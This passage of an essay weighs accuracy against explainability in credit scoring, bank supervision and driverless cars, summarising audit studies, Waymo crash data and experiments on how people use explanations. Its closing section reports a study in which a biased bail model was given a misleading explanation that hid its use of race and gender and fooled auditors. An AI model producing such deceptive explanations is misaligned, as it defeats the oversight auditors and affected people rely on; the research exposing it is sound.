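In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask what a regulator should do if complex models are more accurate. In their analysis, the regulator and the lender have somewhat different goals; for example, the regulator may care more about equal treatment of ethnic groups. The regulator cannot follow a model with hundreds of inputs, but it can see a summary of how the model's scores vary with a few of them. It can either make the lender use a simple model with only a few inputs or allow any model whose summary matches a target that the regulator sets.

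They prove that the second option is better for the regulator if and only if

min over β: average of (f − f\* − xβ)² < min over β: average of (f\* − xβ)²

f is the lender's ideal model, f\* is the regulator's ideal model, x is the small set of inputs that a simple formula uses, and β is the weights it puts on them. The left and right sides can use different inputs. The left side measures how much of the disagreement between lender and regulator the summary would miss. The right side measures how much of the regulator's ideal model a simple formula would miss. An audit is therefore better when the disagreement is easier to describe than the regulator's ideal model.

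If the two disagree only about how much weight to give loans secured on a home, a summary covering that one input shows their entire disagreement. But a model that used only that input would leave out almost everything else that predicts default.

Blattner and colleagues tested the two options on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was a set of decision trees with 518 inputs, and the simple one was a linear formula with five. Both predicted whether someone would repay over the next two years. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The approval gap is how much more often the model would approve people who do not belong to an ethnic minority than people who do.

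| Model the lender uses | Error | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 0.0934 | 4.5 points |
| Simple | 0.1103 | 1.8 points |
| Complex, audited on the inputs that best predict repayment | 0.1025 | 0.9 points |
| Complex, audited on the inputs most related to ethnicity | 0.1031 | About 0 |

About 15% of the borrowers defaulted, so a model that gave everyone the same 15% risk would have an error of about 0.128. The simple model improved on that figure by only about half as much as the unaudited complex model. Both audited models did better than the simple one on accuracy and on the approval gap. The last row shows that an audit works best when the regulator chooses inputs related to its specific concern, rather than the inputs that most affect the model's predictions overall.

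A second test compared the models in good and bad economic conditions. In the good economy, the complex model approved 53% of the people who went on to default and 90% of those who repaid. The simple model approved more of the defaulters (63%) and slightly fewer of those who repaid (88%).

These results do not refute Rudin, because a linear formula with five inputs is much cruder than the models she has in mind. An additive model could use thirty inputs and let the risk from each one rise steeply at first and then level off. The study shows that extreme simplicity sacrifices a lot of accuracy, but not how much a well-built interpretable model would lose. The audit also serves only the regulator. A refused applicant would still need a faithful reason, which the regulator's summary would not provide.

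### Measured gaps on credit data

Studies of credit scoring usually measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, and researchers call a difference of 0.01 one point. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) still uses a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on several credit datasets as its baseline. In that comparison, methods that combine many models gained 3 to 5 points.

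More recent work suggests that careful design can shrink or remove the accuracy gap. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) trains a black box on all the available inputs, uses a post-hoc method to find the most influential ones, and then trains interpretable models on those alone. The black box helps select the inputs but does not decide applications. This approach cut the number of inputs by more than 80% without reducing predictive accuracy.

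*findr* (2026) notes that newer interpretable models can include interactions between pairs of inputs, such as the invented lender's extra penalty for high debts combined with a short history. A traditional scorecard that only adds up points would miss that pattern. But these models stay transparent only if developers restrict which interactions they include, since a formula with thousands of them would be no easier to follow than a neural network.

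Interpretable models may still be less accurate than black boxes. In a general test of explanation methods, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. Given 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box would rank 17 more pairs correctly than the additive model. The study also built predictors from the black box's explanations, and these did nearly as well as the black box. It concludes that an accurate black box with explanations loses little compared with an interpretable model. However, explanations can reproduce most of a model's predictions and still give the wrong reason for a particular refusal.

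Better data may matter more than a more complex model. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) used artificial records of people in Istanbul. The best complex models reached an AUC of about 0.965 with all the data. Adding ten facts about each person to basic social and demographic information improved tree-based models, including a single decision tree, by 3 to 7 points. Artificial data can contain only the patterns its creators put there, so real lenders might gain less. But a lender that wants more accuracy should probably look for better data before giving up a model it can explain.

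### Counting wrongful refusals

On ordinary credit records, a well-built interpretable model seems to match a black-box model's AUC or fall short by up to a few points. At a large lender, even a small loss of accuracy affects many people, but so do false explanations.

Two models each refuse 20,000 of 100,000 applicants. The simple one refuses 13,000 people who would have repaid, and the complex one refuses 12,500. Another 400 of each model's refusals (2%) result from errors in the applicants' data. Applicants get an error corrected only if the refusal letter gives the right reason, because otherwise they don't know what to dispute. The simple model's reasons are always right, and the complex model's are right 70% of the time.

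| | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused although they would have repaid | 13,000 | 12,500 |
| Refused because of an error that nobody corrects | 0 | 120 |
| Total wrongful refusals | 13,000 | 12,620 |

The complex model wrongs 380 fewer people than the simple one, but it leaves 30% of data errors uncorrected. The two models are equal when that 30% amounts to 500 people, meaning that data errors cause about 1,667 of the 20,000 refusals (8.3%). Above that rate, the simple model wrongs fewer people.

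This threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the complex model's reasons were right 90% of the time, the threshold would rise to 25%. If the model's accuracy saved 100 people instead of 500, it would fall to about 1.7%, and the simple model would already do better in the original example. If only half of the people who received a correct reason went on to dispute the error, the threshold would double to about 16.7%, because good explanations would achieve less. The 70% figure for how often the complex model's reasons are right is also a guess, since attribution methods make errors that nobody can measure exactly.

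Assuming the same error rate for both models probably favours the complex one, because a model with 500 inputs can have many more wrong entries than a model with ten. However, each entry usually matters less in the larger model.

The count also gives every wrongful refusal equal weight. The 500 people whom the complex model spares would be refused under the simple model because it misjudges their risk from correct facts. The 120 are refused because of a false fact about them, and the letter points them to the wrong problem. The error stays on their record and can lead other lenders to refuse them too. Some people may also face repeated errors, such as those who share a name with someone else. Someone who thinks lenders owe people a chance to correct the record could reasonably prefer the simple model even though it wrongs more people in total.

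The example also leaves out the lender's interests. Since both models refuse the same number of people, the complex one turns away 500 more applicants who would have defaulted. That saves the lender money and may spare those applicants debts they could not repay. The example ignores the law as well. If the reasons are right only 70% of the time, the lender would send 6,000 letters giving false reasons, which Regulation B does not allow.

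A lender could avoid part of this conflict by showing applicants the data it used as well as its reasons. Applicants could then spot a bankruptcy recorded by mistake, even if the letter gave a different reason for the decision. If the lender used hundreds of inputs, though, they might not know which ones to check.

### A proposal to accept less explanation

Bank supervisors face a similar choice. Existing guidelines often rate complex models as riskier and require closer scrutiny of riskier models. Complex models therefore face the strictest requirements, even though they are the least able to meet them. Gilliéron (2025) argues in *Explainability of an AI system*, a comment for a Swiss banking law centre, that applying such rules strictly would effectively prohibit the most advanced models.

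In a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors first ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Developers could, for example, compare how the two models perform in very different scenarios. Supervisors could then allow a model that falls short of the usual standard of explainability if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better".

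The exception would cover only models that fall a limited way short of the standard, and the supervisor would consider how risky the model's use was. The bank might have to test the model often for stable, repeatable results, monitor its outputs, and strengthen human oversight and data checks. Automatic "circuit breakers" could stop the model in extreme situations. The bank would have to be ready to quickly withdraw any model that could seriously harm customers or the bank itself.

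Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because a mistake could leave the bank too weak to survive a crisis. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter limit on how far such models can reduce the bank's required capital.

Gilliéron doubts whether supervisors can say how large a gap in explainability is acceptable. Performance is also harder to judge than the proposal suggests. A bank that wants an exception has a reason to compare its complex model with a weak simple one, so someone independent of the bank should build the simple model. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute note in a 2023 report, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that complex models may not predict any better than simple ones.

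The safeguards also protect banks better than they protect applicants. Repeatability tests can show that a model gives consistent answers, but not that the answers are correct. A circuit breaker might stop a model that suddenly refuses everyone, but it would not detect that 120 people had someone else's debts on their records. Human reviewers could help those people only if the reviewers could see which facts had affected the decisions. Even if a banking supervisor granted an exception, US and European law would still separately require explanations for refusals, so the proposal makes more sense for internal uses such as detecting fraud or forecasting losses.

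### Waymo's safety record

The accuracy argument for black boxes is stronger in driving. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in interpreting images, and that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She describes image-recognition networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular bird. These networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones, but recognising a bird in a photograph is far easier than driving through a city.

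The best evidence on how safely driverless cars can drive comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed article by Waymo researchers, compares the company's cars with human drivers across 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent nonprofit, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Waymo also updates its figures online.

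| Comparison | Driverless miles | Injury crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 79% fewer |
| IIHS, July 2026 | About 50 million | 81% fewer |
| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer |

The three comparisons cover many of the same miles, so their agreement mainly shows that different methods give similar answers. Waymo most recently reported 841 fewer injury crashes on its website, which implies about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. It also reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

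IIHS staff read 736 crash reports that driverless-car companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They counted crashes serious enough for a police report, including those without injuries. Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were relatively few miles to study.

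In the IIHS study, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, although one might expect unexplained braking to cause more of these crashes. This reduction was smaller than for most types of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

The human benchmark has several limits. It comes from police records and estimates of how far people drive. Many minor crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It also adjusts for its cars spending more time in dense, riskier areas. It cannot adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night, and the benchmark leaves out freeways. None of the cities where Waymo operates gets much snow.

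The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) criticises comparisons with average drivers partly because many older cars lack safety technology, and suggests comparing supervised self-driving Teslas with Teslas driven by people. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that human driving is so dangerous that beating it should not be enough. An alert driver in a new car would be a tougher standard, but Waymo says nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, which makes their crash rate hard to calculate.

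Even with these limits, the difference is too large to dismiss. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a separate comparison of insurance claims that also found substantial reductions. The paper itself compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and people have. It does not use mileage, so it cannot show how often either crashes, but its results match the rate studies' finding that driverless cars do particularly well at intersections and at avoiding crashes that involve no other vehicle.

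### Should a safer driver have to explain itself?

Waymo's record cannot show whether explainability makes driving worse, because nobody has run explainable and unexplainable versions of the same car on the same roads. But it does show how much harm an explanation requirement could cause. Suppose that over the same distance, an unexplainable driverless car has 180 injury crashes, an explainable one has 250, and human drivers have 1,020. Allowing only the explainable car would lead to 70 more injury crashes than using the unexplainable one. If no explainable car existed yet, the same rule would leave people driving and lead to 840 more.

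This is a powerful argument for allowing the unexplainable car, and it supports London's view that proven reliability can matter more than explanation.

The case against begins with the crash record, which covers only the roads, weather and software of the past. A car might drive well because of a pattern that will not hold in the next city, like the network that learned to brake when it saw a dashboard light. Every car with the same software would share the fault. An explanation of one crash could also prevent many others. At Tempe, learning that the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions gave engineers something specific to fix. If such repairs eventually prevented more than 70 injury crashes, the explainable car in the example would become the safer choice.

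A lower total also doesn't determine what the company owes the people its cars still hurt. Some of the 180 crashes might injure people a human driver would have avoided. They would be harmed by a change that mostly benefits others, much like the 120 loan applicants whose errors nobody corrected. Compensation would help, but they could fairly ask for an investigation too.

On balance, if a driverless system has covered hundreds of millions of miles with far fewer injuries than human drivers, it would be hard to justify keeping it off the road for lack of explanations, at least in the conditions where it drove those miles. A new system has no such record, so regulators have to rely more on tests, an understanding of how it works and its safety case. Waymo says that its crash figures do not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgement before it releases new software.

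Regulators who accept a safety record in place of explanations need to be able to check that record. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, because no mileage was available for the other companies. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reported that IIHS also warned that the current system for collecting data "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. A regulator that lets a company run cars whose decisions nobody can explain should at least require it to disclose how far they drive, under what conditions and with which version of the software.

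## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Explaining decisions costs lenders and carmakers money and sometimes makes their models less accurate. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on what people do with the explanations. A loan officer might overrule a wrong refusal, an applicant might dispute an error, and an auditor might notice a biased model. Researchers have run many experiments on people who act on a model's advice, but far fewer on people who receive its decisions.

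Many experiments measure trust, but more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Trust is warranted when people accept advice because it is likely to be correct. Someone who starts accepting more of both correct and wrong advice trusts the model more, but is no better at telling when it is wrong.

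### Staff who check a model's output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, everyone saw the same New York apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

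People who saw a formula with only two inputs were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs, even though accepting the predictions would have made them more accurate on average. For an unusual apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistake less than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average. The researchers suspected that the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment's unusual features.

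Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations made people more accurate, the models were so much better than people that they would have been more accurate alone. In one study, people sorted real hotel reviews from fake ones with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone reached 87%. When a model is that much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to agree with it more often will improve their results.

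Bansal and colleagues used models about as accurate as their 1,626 participants, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the model gave 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, and explanations written by a person instead of software did not significantly improve accuracy. Book reviews were a partial exception, as explanations improved people's performance by about 5% when the model was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were easy to see.

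Reviews of many experiments also find little benefit from explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. Giving people a model's predictions and explanations together improved their performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile. Explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations compared with predictions alone, enough to move an average person to about the 54th percentile. When studies at high risk of bias were excluded, this added benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Counterfactual explanations had no measurable effect, although their effect did not differ significantly from that of other types.

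### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer, so its explanations might be especially persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions accepted right ones more often than wrong ones. Adding explanations written by a language model raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as right ones, and people's decisions became no more accurate on average.

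*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that drew on several kinds of data, and reports a small improvement in how often people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. They did so in 61.8% of cases when they saw only an overall recommendation, and in 63.9% when they also saw an explanation in words. The figure rose to 66.9% when they also saw separate advice from each kind of data.

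These gains came from people following the AI more often, not from getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Following it more often helped because, across the whole experiment, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. With a less accurate AI, the same explanations could make decisions worse.

People can also use a written explanation as evidence against an answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, some participants looked for logical fallacies in the AI's explanations and treated any they found as a sign that its answer was unreliable. Overall, though, people who used the explanations more reported relying on the system slightly more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. These are correlations, so people who already trusted the system may have preferred its explanations.

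### Conditions that help reviewers

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main approaches to reducing over-reliance. One encourages people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other helps them understand the system and how reliable it is.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had some success with the first. In their fourth experiment, participants who saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model's price more than other participants did, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. A lender could similarly warn staff when an applicant is unlike the people in the model's training data. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and again the formula did not make them worse at correcting mistakes. That experiment changed several things at once, so it is weaker evidence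 that making an estimate first solves the problem.

According to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations may reduce over-reliance if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A loan officer can quickly check an explanation such as "bankruptcy in March 2023, page 4 of the credit report". "Payment record: −25 points" sounds just as precise, but the officer would have to investigate further to check it.

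People may also need to find out whether they were right. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The Living Library's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* reports the gap as 0.23 standard deviations.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies behind that result. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and the correct answers, the combination did about 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone.

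Combining explanations with feedback is promising but uncertain. Only 24 of the 370 results involved both, their average effect could plausibly be zero, and no study had varied the feedback to test its effect. Feedback is evidently not enough to make explanations useful, because Bansal and colleagues told people after every answer whether they were right, and explanations still did not help.

Loan officers also get poor feedback at work, because they may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted. A lender could let them practise on old loans with known outcomes, but those would cover only applicants it had approved.

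### What human review can catch

European, UK and Colorado law give people some right to have a human review an automated decision. That right protects an applicant only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong refusal. Explanations may make reviewers worse at recognising wrong refusals even when a study finds no change in their average accuracy.

Suppose a model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants and is right about 800 of them. Without explanations, reviewers uphold 90% of the correct refusals and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 95% and 80%.

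| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right refusals upheld | 720 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Wrong refusals overturned | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Correct decisions in total | 800 | 800 |

The reviewers are right equally often with and without explanations. But when they have explanations, they help half as many of the people the law is meant to protect, while the lender avoids 40 more bad loans. These numbers are invented, but they show why a lender or regulator should measure the two kinds of mistake separately. It could add cases with known errors to the reviewers' work and count how many they catch.

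Experienced staff do not always defer to a model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US college. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. Their decisions barely depended on whether they saw the more favourable score. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) cites a study at a large bank in which most managers did not change their beliefs after seeing a model's insights about loan performance.

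Neither result shows that the staff made better decisions than the models, because someone who ignores a model also ignores its good advice. The admissions experiment did not test explanations either, but it suggests that over-reliance may be less of a problem among professionals used to judging a full application themselves. That may not hold for a loan officer who has two minutes to approve a refusal.

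### What refused applicants do with reasons

The most relevant experiment on customers comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge five decisions made with an algorithm's help. Two decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals.

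In one wrongful refusal, the algorithm used a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it relied entirely on debt collection and left out the applicant's £180,000 income and low use of credit. In the third, it did not use important facts, including an income of £280,000.

One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each fact and the average for past applicants. The other groups saw explanations that focused on how the algorithm used the data. The table shows how many people judged the decisions correctly and how many felt confident they could challenge one.

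| Explanation | All five decisions | False data | Reliance on one fact | Important facts ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Inputs used and their importance | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Inputs used, importance, sources and averages | 78% | 94% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the decision rule | 75% | 92% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

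People who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning felt more confident but were worse at spotting bad reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people may have checked whether the algorithm followed its rule rather than whether the rule made sense. The extra information may also have made the mistakes harder to notice. This finding raises a concern about the EU's right to an explanation of the procedure a company applied, because people who understand a procedure may be more inclined to accept it.

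Almost everyone caught the false data, but they could compare it with the applicant's true details. A US refusal notice may list only "collection accounts", without the entry that the lender relied on. The experiment also paid people for correct answers, and it counted refusals as "wrong" if they did not match the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment. Real applicants have more at stake, but they may also be upset, busy or unwilling to believe that they are a poor risk.

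There is little evidence about what people do after a real refusal. Belton and colleagues say little is known about whether explanations help consumers contest wrong decisions. In the 2013 federal study of US credit reports, about four in five people who disputed an error got their report changed. However, the researchers had helped participants look for errors, so the result does not show how many people would act on a refusal letter. The regulator gave no comparison group for the Apple Card advice programme, so that evidence is also inconclusive.

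Surveys suggest that many customers do not understand the reasons they get. In a survey of 2,199 US cardholders, 63% said they did not clearly understand decisions about credit limits, according to PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions*. One-third thought at least one decision in the past three years had been unfair, as did nearly 60% of those with poor credit. In an older survey reported by CNNMoney (2014), almost half of the lenders thought unclear explanations were frustrating customers, and only 10% translated their explanations into Spanish.

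Researchers have more often measured whether decisions seem fair. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), 325 people rated loan and insurance refusals that came with one of four kinds of explanation or none. According to Belton and colleagues' summary, the kind of explanation mattered less than the situation in which a company used the algorithm. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) was designed to compare four explanations of a loan refusal, from a list of the applicant's data to counterfactuals. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), people played a loan game in which they could try to improve their credit level, then said how fair they thought the model was.

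People care whether an explanation seems fair, but that is a poor measure of whether it helped them, since even a false explanation can seem fair. A lender could run a better test by randomly assigning applicants to receive different accurate letters, then comparing how many in each group corrected an error or obtained affordable credit within two years. Lenders already send the letters and keep the records, so the test need not cost much.

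### Drivers and passengers

In 2015, Jeamin Koo and co-authors tested spoken messages in a driving simulator with a car that could brake by itself. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking", drove poorly. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better when they did. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

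These drivers still had to control the car, so a reason could help them decide what to do next. A passenger in a robotaxi can do much less with the same information, though it might help them stay calm or decide whether to call for help.

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman et al., 2024) reports a simulated driving study of how 232 people responded to errors in a car's explanations. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and led them to rate its driving ability lower, although it drove identically with and without them. If people judge the driving partly by the explanations, good explanations might also make a car that drives badly seem safer.

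More recent studies have also measured trust and comfort. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) randomly assigned 206 licensed drivers to an interface that gave either a lot of information or a little, in motorway and suburban scenarios. The drivers chose what to do and then rated their confidence, comfort and trust. *When2Talk* (2026) concerns when a car should speak, and its questionnaire also covers whether the car interrupted what the passenger was doing. This is useful because passengers would soon be annoyed by a car that explained every use of the brakes.

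Higher trust ratings show that passengers feel better, which may be reason enough to provide explanations in a car with an excellent safety record. But the ratings do not show whether the trust is warranted. To find out, researchers would have to include both safe and unsafe driving in their studies and test whether explanations help people tell them apart.

Explanations may matter more to passengers who cannot see the road, since they may have no other way to find out why the car has stopped. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) interviewed blind and low-vision people about fully automated vehicles. Several were used to relying on taxi drivers, support workers and strangers, and one said, "We hand over trust to somebody else every day." But their trust had limits, and the car would need to give timely explanations and behave consistently to keep it.

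### Auditors and misleading explanations

An auditor is supposed to distrust a model until evidence shows that it works properly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed how a misleading explanation can overcome that distrust. They built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Among those who saw the model itself, 9.1% said yes.

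Others saw only an explanation that left out race and gender and cited past jail time and missed court dates, which the model did not use. Of these students, 88% trusted the model. The explanation matched the model's predictions about 98% of the time, because other facts about the defendants could stand in for race and gender. An auditor who checked only for matching predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

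Only about ten people read each version, and they were students, not professional auditors. The experiment shows that an explanation can create unwarranted trust, but it does not show how often companies' explanations do so. In a small follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including how it treated people of different races, and only one trusted the model.
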